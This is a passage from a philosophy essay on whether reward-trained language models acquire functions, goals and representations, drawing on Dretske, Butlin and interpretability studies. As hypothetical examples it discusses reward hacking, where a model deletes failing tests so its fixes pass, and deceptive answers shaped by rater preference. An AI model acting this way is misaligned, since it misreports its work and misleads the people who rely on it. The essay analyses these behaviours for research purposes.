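The network's tendencies are not separate objects, as synapses are, so this reply is open to the objection that the "population" is only a new name for a list of probabilities. The detective has a list of probabilities too, and some of her suspects stay on it longer than others. But the network's tendency to answer confidently produces confident answers, and what happens to those answers strengthens or weakens the tendency, whereas the detective's opinion of the butler has no effect on whether his fingerprints are on the knife.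 The tendency's own past effects therefore explain why it is still there, which is the central idea of a selected-effects function.

Readers who still find talk of a population forced can use Shea's account of functions from feedback, which does not require one. The policy-gradient rule fits his account very closely, because the formula that changes the policy includes the reward for past outputs. Several other philosophers, including Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin, also allow feedback to create functions without selection, as Garson notes. Garson rejects their view, partly because of cases like the gas leak. Shea's account excludes that case, so it gives the simpler answer, provided that changing a network's weights in this way counts as learning in the relevant sense.

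### Keeping the best and copying it

Selection is much easier to see in best-of-N fine-tuning, another common training method. The model produces N outputs for each prompt, and a scoring program keeps the best one and discards the rest. The developers then train the model to reproduce the selected outputs, just as they would train it on good answers written by people.

In the example with the hedged and confident answers, suppose that N is 2. A confident answer survives unless both outputs are hedged, so one survives 75% of the time. If fine-tuning makes the model match the surviving outputs exactly, the probability of a confident answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A second round raises it to about 0.94. With N equal to 4, it would reach 0.94 in a single round.

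This procedure meets all of Hull, Langman and Glenn's requirements for selection. The outputs vary, their results determine which are kept, and those kept serve as examples for the next round. It also avoids Kingsbury's problem about red blood cells, because earlier outputs are themselves the patterns for later ones. If the scoring program had kept a different output, training would have pushed the model towards that one instead.

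Yet fine-tuning on these outputs also moves a single set of weights along a computed gradient. For each output it keeps, the algorithm uses the same $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$ as the policy-gradient rule. For the first update, best-of-N fine-tuning and GRPO differ mainly in the number that multiplies this gradient. In best-of-N, it is 1 for the winner and 0 for every other output, while in GRPO it is the advantage, which can take many values and is negative for outputs that did worse than average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 can be written as training on the model's own earlier outputs that contrasts successes with failures and penalizes moving too far from a reference policy.

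So if best-of-N fine-tuning is selection, GRPO's use of a gradient does not rule it out as selection. GRPO lowers the probability of failures as well as copying successes, and this has the same kind of result as leaving the failures out, as happens when an unsuccessful animal has no offspring. In both cases the alternatives take up a larger share. A critic could also deny that even best-of-N creates functions, because people chose the scoring program and decided to train on the winners. That objection is about where the reward comes from, and it would apply equally to a pigeon fed by an experimenter.

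## Can an artificial learner have functions that its designers did not give it?

The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer connected it to the furnace for that purpose. Developers also build neural networks for a purpose and choose the rewards used to train them, so it might seem that any functions a network has were given to it by its developers. Dretske went further and denied that anything artificial could be intelligent.

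### Dretske on artificial intelligence

Dretske (1993) argues in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that intelligence cannot be artificial. In Butlin's summary, genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had mentioned learning in connectionist systems, the forerunners of today's neural networks, five years earlier in *Explaining Behavior*.

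The first premise comes from Dretske's theory of recruitment. An intelligent system acts as it does because of what its internal states represent, and Dretske thought this happens only when the system's own experience has connected those states to its behaviour. A thermostat does not meet this condition, and neither would a chess program whose rules programmers wrote by hand, however well it played.

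The second premise is harder to defend, because "artificial" can describe either a machine or the connections inside it. If biologists assembled a young rat out of chemicals and put it in a Skinner box, it would still have to learn to press the lever, and nobody would have made the connection between the light and the pressing. Similarly, engineers build a neural network and its training program, but the weights usually start as random numbers, and the engineers don't know which values will work. So Dretske's argument applies to machines whose makers set the connections by hand, but not to machines that are trained. He could reply that intelligence acquired through training isn't artificial, even if the machine is, but he would then be conceding that machines can be intelligent.

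*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same journal issue, questions how much a system has to acquire for itself. A machine can contain a state from the start that only later comes to represent something, so engineers could build in states "destined" to acquire particular representational properties. For example, a fruit-picking robot might leave the factory with a detector for ripe tomatoes and a weak connection from the detector to its gripper. The connection grows stronger each time the robot picks a good tomato. The engineers can predict this, but the detector still gains control of the gripper through the robot's own successes.

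### Functions and goals

Butlin argues that learning gives functions to the features of machines, and he describes natural selection and learning in the same abstract terms. A population or a system has features that determine how it responds to inputs from its environment. The responses have effects, and feedback from the environment then determines which features persist and which change. If a feature persists because of a certain effect, its function is to produce that effect. In the image classifier AlexNet, the pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas therefore has the function of producing the output "panda".

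Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does when it pumps blood without being an agent that pursues pumping. Butlin uses instrumental value to explain why DQN, the system that learned Atari games, seems to pursue a high score while AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. An output has instrumental value if it helps to bring about good results later. In a game where a key opens a door with treasure behind it, picking up the key has instrumental value even if it earns no points.

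On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Through a process that involves learning, it has come to fit at least some of its outputs to its inputs.
2. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences this process, whose function is to promote a specific kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

DQN meets both conditions. It learns to pick up the key because doing so leads to situations where it can score. AlexNet meets only the first, since its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet's training algorithm would ignore the effect. Butlin holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals. A function can belong to one part of a system, but a goal belongs to the whole, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over time. He doesn't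 mean that DQN has its goal in mind, as a person might.

### Bandits, mimics and frozen systems

Training by reward is not always enough to meet the second condition. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system repeatedly chooses among several levers and learns which gives the highest average reward. Butlin says that systems that solve these problems are generally not agents, because pulling one lever does not change the situation they face next.

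The rat in the Skinner box does not have the same problem. Pressing the lever doesn't affect when the light next comes on, but it does make food appear, which the rat then has to go and eat. Rats can also learn much longer sequences, such as the route through a maze. The instrumental view concerns the learning process, so a rat is still an agent when it is put in a simple box.

Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The second network picks up the key whenever DQN would, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The key's usefulness helped to shape DQN's behaviour, whereas the second network was trained only to match DQN's recorded outputs. Two networks can therefore behave identically even though only one has a goal.

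Engineers often stop changing a network's weights once it performs well enough. Butlin counts a DQN frozen in this way as an agent, though one could object that it can no longer learn. He judges agency by what explains a network's outputs, and the frozen DQN still picks up the key because of what happened when it did so in training. He also concludes that a network becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

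Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he had discussed the year before, works this way. It keeps one table of the situations each action leads to and another of the rewards in each situation. Before acting, it calculates the expected total reward of every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps. DQN picks up the key because similar moves led to points in the past, whereas R-Max would pick it up because it predicts from its tables that the key will open the door and that there is treasure behind it.

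AlexNet, the bandit systems and the mimic all lack goals on Butlin's account, but they can have features with functions. Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception requires only a function, so a system can meet it without being an agent.

### Are today's language models agents?

Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. During this training, a model's prediction has no effect on the text that comes next. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but the model has not learned to choose words for the sake of this effect.

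This verdict still holds for base models, even if they plan ahead. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state representing the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the new line and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin compare this state to an intention. But on the view Butlin defended in 2022, planning ahead would not be agency if the model did it only to predict the next word more accurately.

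Reinforcement learning changes the answer, but how much is less clear when the model is rewarded for a single reply. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and is rewarded only if its final answer is correct. If it first writes "340 + 68", it is more likely to finish with 408. The working is not rewarded directly, but it becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so training makes the model more likely to write it. If each word counts as an output, the model has learned to produce some outputs for their effects on later inputs, but if the whole reply counts as one output, it has only solved a kind of bandit problem.

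Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a similar question, whether something is an agent, has no answer until we choose where its boundary lies, what makes it the source of its actions, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting to the environment. They consider these choices arbitrary. A thermostat, for example, can count as an agent under one set of choices and not under another.

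In a later paper, Butlin did count chatbots trained by reinforcement as agents. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, he argued that the training makes them sensitive to instrumental value at the level of individual words, but noted that it rewards replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations. This limits what a chatbot can learn. A clarifying question might lead to a much better answer two messages later, but if the reward depends on one reply, the chatbot is rewarded only for how good the question looks to the rater at the time.

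Developers now also train language models on long tasks in which the model uses tools, for example by running a program, reading the result and then deciding what to do next. Suppose a model has to fix a faulty program and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests at the end, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts. In four it begins by reading the error log, and three of these succeed. In the other four it starts editing immediately, and only one succeeds. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so under GRPO each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The average advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for attempts that begin with the log and −0.5 for the others. Training therefore makes the model more likely to read the log first, although reading it earned no reward directly.

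This meets both of Butlin's conditions. The model's commands affect what it reads next, and the update favours commands that led to success later. The algorithm does not have to record which situation each command led to. Butlin says that an older method, Monte Carlo control, does not have to record this either. It tries a fixed policy many times, averages the total reward that followed each action, and then shifts towards the actions with the highest averages. He considers this enough for agency, because the situations an action leads to still affect the rewards that follow it. It also matters less how we divide up the model's outputs, because the replies to its commands come from another program and so we can't treat the whole task as one long output.

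But reinforcement learning doesn't explain everything such a model does. Human programmers often read the error log first, so the model may have acquired this habit by imitating them in pre-training, much as the mimic acquired its habits from DQN. Butlin thinks networks become agents by degrees, so a language model may have goals in some of what it does and only imitate in the rest. Whether the model also acts for reasons depends on whether it predicts the results of its commands and uses those predictions to choose between them. It may write out predictions before acting, but these may not determine its choice.

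A language model can also respond to feedback without any change in its weights. In Smallville, a simulated town described in the lecture slides, 25 characters each relied on a language model and a store of written memories. Software repeatedly gave the model a character's goals and relevant memories and asked what the character should do next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions. According to the slides, Butlin counts these systems as agents and finds an even clearer case in Reflexion, a system designed to evaluate its own attempts and use the results in later ones. People supply the goal in the prompt, but the system can draw its methods for reaching that goal from its own experience.

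### Does the reward make the functions the trainers' own?

The trainers' control over rewards does not obviously distinguish networks from animals. Evolution made food rewarding to the rat, and the experimenter decided that pressing the lever would bring food. Yet nobody concludes that the rat's lever pressing has only the functions that evolution or the experimenter gave it. The cases differ in how much someone or something other than the learner determined in advance.

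| System | What counts as success | Which output to give | Which internal state produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| AlexNet | Engineers | Engineers, through the labels | Training |
| DQN | Engineers, through the game score | Training | Training |
| Rat | Evolution, through the taste for food | Learning | Learning |

The engineers who trained AlexNet decided that it should label pandas "panda", so the function of that output comes largely from them, but they did not decide which pattern of activity would detect pandas. DQN's engineers decided even less, because they never specified which joystick action it should take.

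Food keeps a rat alive, but a network gets no benefit from a reward, which is only a number used to calculate an update. This difference matters if functions have to contribute to the good of an organism. On Shea's account, though, feedback alone can create functions, as it does for the child who learns to clap for a parent's smile.

The case for separate functions is strongest when training produces a tendency the developers did not want. Suppose the model that fixes programs sometimes deletes a test that the program fails. The program then passes all the remaining tests, the model gets its reward, and deleting tests becomes more common. The developers made this possible by choosing the reward, but they did not intend it and would have prevented it if they had noticed. The model has this tendency because deleting tests brought rewards, so on the accounts that let feedback create functions,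 the tendency's function is to get those rewards.

Someone can determine what succeeds without choosing the functions that result. A farmer who sprays a field with poison largely determines which insects survive. After some years, most of the insects may be able to break the poison down. This ability has the function of protecting the insects, even though the farmer created the conditions that favoured it and wanted to kill them.

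The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw a similar distinction in arguing that some language agents have beliefs and desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* excludes marionettes because the puppeteer's beliefs about each movement explain why the marionette makes it. Language agents pass this test because no designer had beliefs about their particular outputs. We can extend this test from mental states to functions. The engineer's beliefs about the metal strip explain why it controls the furnace, but no developer's beliefs about deleting tests explain why the model deletes them.

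A defender of derived functions could still say that the tendency to delete tests gets its function from the training algorithm, which people designed to increase reward. That would make people the ultimate source of the function, as evolution is for the rat. But as with the rat, only the history of rewards would show what this particular behaviour is for.

### Copies that never learned

A rat that has learned to press a lever is the same animal that was given food for pressing it. The developers of a language model, by contrast, train one set of weights, freeze it and copy it to many computers, and the copies take part in millions of conversations. No copy has ever received a reward, so it is not obvious what the learner was or whether it still exists.

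Beckmann and Butlin compare several answers to a related question: what should we count as the individual if language models have anything like minds? One candidate is the model, meaning the abstract function defined by a particular architecture and set of weights. On this definition, the model cannot be what learned, because training changes the weights and so produces a different model. Another candidate is the hardware running the model. But one machine can process many conversations at once, and one conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California.

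Of the candidates earlier philosophers proposed, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because the model's internal states carry information from earlier words to later ones, as the "rabbit" state did. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model usually processes the transcript again and recreates nearly the same states. Beckmann and Butlin also think an individual might be a persona, a stable character the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. A virtual instance begins with its weights already frozen, so, like the individual copies, it was never trained.

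The boundary of the learner is uncertain even during training, because the network produces the outputs but a separate program calculates the updates. Abel and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one could draw an agent's boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. If the learner includes the training program, it changes itself in response to feedback, but developers remove part of it when they release the model. If the learner is only the network, something outside it makes all the changes.

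We can attribute functions to copies without settling these questions. Your heart did not exist when natural selection favoured your ancestors' hearts, but it has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped. Copied weights meet Kingsbury's three conditions for copying more clearly than pecks do. The new weights have the same values as the old ones, exist because of them, and would have been different if the old ones had been different. So if a state in the original network had the function of indicating something, the corresponding state in each copy has that function too.

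For Dretske, a state is a belief only if its content explains an individual's behaviour through that individual's own learning. If each copy is a separate individual, it resembles the moth that inherited its response to bats, so its states can have functions but are not beliefs. A copy might still learn within a conversation, for instance by trying a command, reading the error message and choosing a different command next time.

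Copies also create a problem for Butlin, who says his 2022 claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms. He counts a frozen network as an agent because learning explains its outputs. But if engineers copy DQN's weights onto a new computer, the usefulness of keys plays no part in the copying, just as it played no part in the mimic's training. In both cases, the usefulness of the key explains the new system's behaviour only through its effect on DQN. Butlin could reply that copying the weights preserves the mechanism that learning built, whereas the mimic may produce the same actions in a different way. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes agency depend on inheriting the right mechanism and not only on how the system itself learned.

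### A duplicate with no history

Suppose a computer fills a file with random numbers, and by chance they exactly match the weights of a trained language model. If the model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, the odds against this are 2 to the power of 16 billion to one, so it will never happen. The human version of this case is known to philosophers as swampman, a chance double like the one Millikan discusses. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first, and his view implies the same about the random network. The network would answer questions exactly as the trained model does, but nothing in it would have a function.

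Some accounts of agency don't depend on a system's past. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. If the trained model has this ability, so does its duplicate, which would then be an agent from the start. This definition is more natural for predicting what a system will do, because the duplicate and the original will do the same things. But it doesn't explain why the original's internal states cause the outputs they do, which is what Dretske wanted to explain. For the random duplicate, the only such explanation is chance.

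Ordinary copies have a history even when nobody knows it. If a company publishes a model's weights without describing how it trained them, users may be unable to tell which tendencies earned rewards and which were side effects, but those facts still exist. The random network has no such history. It could gain functions later if someone trained it, or if people kept and copied it because its answers were useful.

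## Does training language models by reward recruit states they already had?

The case for saying that networks acquire functions has rested so far on how training algorithms work and on invented examples of an internal state C. Researchers can also look for such states in real models, by comparing a model before and after further training. If reward training recruits states as Dretske described, then for some internal state C, condition F and output M:

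1. C carried information about F before reward training.
2. C did not cause M at that time.
3. C causes M after reward training.
4. C came to cause M because it carried information about F.

To find out what information a network contains, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict F from the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). If a probe can detect whether a worked solution contains a mistake, the activations carry information about the mistake, but the network may not use that information.

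Steering tests whether a state causes an output. Researchers pick a pattern of activity, $v$, and add it to the activations, $h$, while the model is writing:

$h' = h + \alpha v$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If the steered model produces M much more often, and random patterns of the same size don't have this effect, the pattern can cause M. Researchers can steer the model before and after training to see whether training gave the pattern this effect. They can also remove the pattern and see whether M stops.

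The claim about why C came to cause M is harder to test, because it concerns the model's history. An experimenter could train a second rat that gets just as much food for pressing the lever, but gets it whether or not the light is on. If the light came to control this rat's pressing too, the link between light and food would not explain the first rat's behaviour. Similarly, an experimenter could retrain a copy of the original model, rewarding M equally often whether or not F holds. If C still comes to cause M, something other than the link between F and reward explains the connection.

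### Backtracking

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they often stop partway ("Wait, ...") to try another approach, a behavior called backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it.

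They collected 300 solutions by the reasoning model and had another model, GPT-4o, mark the backtracking in them. They then ran the same text through the base model and recorded the activations in layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) before each backtrack. To get a direction to steer with, they subtracted the average activation over the whole text from these activations.

When Ward and colleagues added this direction to the reasoning model's activations, the model backtracked much more. The base model never backtracked, even though the direction came from its own activations. A direction calculated from the reasoning model gave the same results, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect. The base model's direction did not simply make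 the word "wait" more likely, so it seems to represent something more abstract.

This looks a lot like recruitment, since the same state exists in both models but causes backtracking in only one. It is less clear what the state carries information about, because the direction was active across much of the text and its strength did not reliably predict where the model would backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together.

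A bigger problem is that the smaller model, like the mimic that learned to copy DQN's moves, never received any rewards itself. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement but made the smaller model by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on text that R1 had written. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can connect an existing state to a new output, but not that rewards can do it.

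Learning by imitation could still be a case of recruitment, because Dretske's conditions don't require reward. But imitation would connect C to backtracking because C tended to occur where R1 backtracked, whether or not backtracking helped at that point.

### Knowing when to take a step

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, four by distillation, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, by imitation and then reinforcement.

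They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into a limited set of recurring patterns. For each kind, they trained a steering direction that made the base model take that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, its activations determined which kind of step to steer the base model towards.

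For the models trained purely by reinforcement, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematical accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. The largest base model solved 69.5% of a set of school maths problems, its hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random in two of these hybrids, the share closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For the distilled models, the hybrids closed an average of only 11% of the gap, and roughly none of it for the pair that Ward and colleagues had studied.

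Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already take, whereas distillation teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that the distilled models' low scores might instead be due to limits in their method.

In Dretske's terms, their results suggest that M was available before reward training, just as the rat could already lean on things before it learned about the lever, but they don't show whether C was too. The reasoning model determined when the hybrid took each step, so the base model may not have contained any state that marked the right moments. Reward training could have recruited such a state or created one.

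In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's activations change from one sentence of a solution to the next. They describe the model as switching between a few internal states, each of which tends to last for several sentences. In all four pairs they compared, the reasoning model switched less randomly than its base model. Shifting a base model's activations towards the reasoning model's pattern helped the base model with difficult problems that it otherwise failed.

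One explanation they offer is that rewarding whole solutions favours models that stick with an approach, which would amplify a structure the base model already had. Their comparisons can't test this. Three of the four reasoning models were distilled from R1, so rewards played no direct part in their training, and in the fourth, QwQ-32B, the effects of rewards are mixed with those of imitation.

### A model that could already see the cards

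*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation closer to the rat's. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that takes in both images and text. In one game, the model sees number cards and has to build an equation that comes to 12. Its success rate rose from 1.56% to 81.25% over 150 training steps.

The model has one part that processes images and another that produces text. Throughout training, a probe on the output of the image part could identify the cards with 98% to 100% accuracy. So the model had the information before it received any rewards, much as the rat could see the light before it learned to press the lever. Networks can also learn more abstract information without rewards. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that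 had learned only to predict sequences of moves in a simulated grid. A probe in its middle layers could identify the current subgoal about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues did not steer the model's representation of the cards, so we don't know how much that representation influenced the model's moves before or after training. The model may have failed at first because it was bad at arithmetic, or because it didn't write its equations in the required form.

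They did find signs that the text part of the model had learned to use images better. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the accuracy of a probe for the number of holes in the ice stayed between 66% and 69% on the image part, but rose from 81% to 92% in a middle layer of the text part. The text part also paid slightly more attention to images after training. When the researchers artificially increased this attention in the untrained model, it got better at answering questions about pictures, though it did not match the trained model. But answering such questions is a different output from making a move in the game.

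### Reusing features and building new ones

If reward training mostly recruits existing states, it should leave much of the network's internal structure in place. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on the same maths questions in different ways. By their measure, the model's internal representations of maths problems shifted by 8.5 under reinforcement learning and by 19.2 and 21.4 under two versions of supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar contrast for attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Reinforcement learning preserved about 68% of the heads that the base model relied on for a task, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning.

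These results fit recruitment, but a state can also survive training because training never affected it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, went further by intervening on particular features, which are recurring patterns in the activations. They took questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and identified features that were more active on them after reinforcement learning, 50 in one model and 16 in another.

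Switching off the 50 features made the first model get more than 40% of these questions wrong on two of the five tests. The features therefore help cause its correct answers. Amplifying the same features also helped the base models. On a science test, the second base model then correctly answered 56% of the questions it had previously missed.

So the features could already improve the base model's answers when something activated them strongly enough. Reward training seems to have changed what activates them, whereas in Ward and colleagues' distilled model, training changed what a state does once it is active. Dretske's recruitment is the second kind of change, since it gives C a new effect. To fit Shi and colleagues' results to his account, we would have to find an earlier state that indicates when these features are useful and that reward training connected to them. Shi and colleagues did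 not look for one.

Reward training may also build features the base model lacked. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned by reinforcement to request external tools in a fixed format. They used a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features. When they rebuilt the base model's activations from this set, the base model named the right tool 6.8% of the time, up from 0%, but still never produced the required format. Something the base model lacked therefore seems to control the format.

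It is less clear how separate the new features are. Shportko and colleagues had set aside part of the crosscoder for features found only in the trained model, and when they removed this restriction, the features no longer formed a distinct group. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also describes attention heads that appear during GRPO training and later disappear.

Researchers have a similar dispute about whether reward training gives models new abilities. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 maths problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29. But *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviours that the base model almost never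 produced. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also cites evidence that long training can let models solve some problems they previously couldn't. Recruitment is therefore at most part of what reward training does.

### Did the correlation make the difference?

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides the best evidence that a correlation can explain what reward training connects. The researchers gave a model arithmetic problems with symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model first learned from examples to work either forwards or backwards. The researchers chose the method for each example at random, so the kind of problem did not indicate which method to use.

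They also trained models on only one method. On problems with 6 to 9 operations, before any reinforcement learning, these models had the following accuracy:

| Method | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 97.1% | 10.7% |
| Backwards | 11.9% | 38.9% |

Each method is therefore rewarded mainly on one kind of problem, as pressing the lever is rewarded only when the light is on. After reinforcement learning, the model that could use both methods worked forwards to find results and backwards to find starting numbers. Its accuracy rose from 47% to about 96%, partly because it got better at working backwards. When 90% of the training problems required finding results, it worked forwards about 90% of the time and still solved both kinds, so training had not just made the more common method its default.

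The difference in rewards is the obvious explanation for this matching. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not identify the internal state that distinguishes the two kinds of problem, or retrain the model without the difference in rewards. They could have removed the difference by rewarding both methods half the time on both kinds of problem. Each method's average advantage would then be zero, so we would expect no matching to develop.

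That expectation needs testing, because models sometimes improve even when their rewards are random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. So any internal states that gained influence during the random training did not gain it because they indicated correct answers.

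There are several competing explanations. One is that clipping, which limits the size of each update, amplifies habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. This would resemble Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, in which the more common of two equally rewarded dispositions increased its lead. Another is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers.

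The effect is limited. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer test. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that random rewards on a broad range of prompts severely damaged the model's abilities. Still, improvement after reward training is weak evidence of recruitment unless the same model fails to improve with uninformative rewards.

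States can also gain influence as a side effect of training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, undoing the hint's effect on eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Most of the base models they tested already followed hints in ordinary text. In a chat format, a base model began following hints after fine-tuning on about 200 general examples of an assistant's replies. None of these examples contained a hint, so hints could not have been correlated with anything in them.

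Reinforcement learning then made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between models from before and after this stage, which moved each model's response to hints 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. They found where much of the change took place, but did not show that following hints had earned rewards.

Even when a correlation with reward explains a change, the correlation may involve something trivial. Many of the features that grew most in Du and colleagues' main experiment marked mathematical symbols, new steps and the formatting around answers. The grading program accepted only answers in a particular format. Steering the original model with these features raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%, but accuracy changed much less when the researchers graded answers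 regardless of format. If these features acquired a function, it may have been to put answers in the format the grader accepted.

No study here establishes all four of Dretske's requirements for a single state. Zhang and colleagues show that information can be present in a model before reward training, and Shi and colleagues show that particular features affect answers after it. Ward and colleagues provide the clearest case of a state that had no such effect before training, but their model learned by imitation rather than by reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make it likely that a correlation with success can explain a new connection, but they studied behaviour rather than an internal state.

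### States that already had a use

Pre-training shapes a base model's internal states because they help the model predict text. If supervised learning can create functions, as Butlin argues, many of these states already have one before reward training begins. Suppose a state is active when a worked solution contains a mistake. This would help a base model predict what comes next, since an author who has made a mistake may go back and correct it. If reward training later makes the same state trigger a careful check, it gives a new use to a state that already had a function.

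The rat's state also had other effects. For example, light makes a rat's pupils narrow, and the rat can learn to press a lever without changing that response. A language model, however, has only one kind of output, the next token, so if rewards make it more likely to write "Wait" after a mistake, the continuations that pre-training favoured become less likely. The state's new function may therefore replace its old one.

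This also makes it unrealistic to require that C had no influence on M before reward training. People sometimes write "wait, that's wrong", so a base model will probably have at least a weak tendency to do so too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 3% to 15% of ordinary models' responses and 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses. For language models, it makes more sense to ask whether C's influence on M grew, and whether rewards explain the increase. If a model checks its work after 10% of its mistakes before reward training and after 60% afterwards, pre-training explains the original tendency and rewards might explain the increase.

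Whether the state is in error can depend on which of the two histories determines its function. Suppose the state becomes active in response to working that is correct but clumsy, of a kind that authors often revise. It may be accurate if its function is to indicate that the author is about to revise, but it is wrong if its function is to indicate a mistake. Retraining the base model with checks rewarded equally often after correct and incorrect working would help to settle which history matters more. If the state came to trigger checks just as strongly, its usefulness in detecting mistakes during reward training would not explain its influence on checking.

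## When does a function acquired in training count as a function to mislead?

A state can misrepresent something without anyone deceiving anyone. Suppose a language model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because one of its internal states misrepresents Sydney as the capital. The model gives you a false belief, but only by passing on its own mistake. Now suppose another model has a state that correctly indicates that the capital is Canberra, but it answers "Sydney" because raters preferred that answer during training. The second model is the better candidate for deception, even though nothing in it has to be in error.

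Recruitment explains how the first model can be wrong, but not how an output could have the function of misleading someone. Whether an output has that function depends on how it affected the people or systems judging it, and on whether that effect explains why the model still produces it.

Both kinds of failure can occur in a single exchange. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) describes the pied babbler of southern Africa. Adults make a purring call when they bring food to the nest, and by the age of 14 days the nestlings have learned to associate the call with food. In the days after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when a predator is nearby and there is no food. The fledglings come to the adult, which leads them away from the danger. In Dretske's terms, learning has given some state in the fledgling the function of indicating food, and that state now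 misrepresents. The adult isn't mistaken about anything, but its call is deceptive if the function of calling at such times is to produce the fledgling's mistake.

### What the functional definition requires

Artiga and Paternotte's full definition has two conditions. Something is deceptive if and only if:

1. It has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing someone from acquiring a piece of information.
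2. It leads to a misinformative state.

Deception requires success, because a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive.

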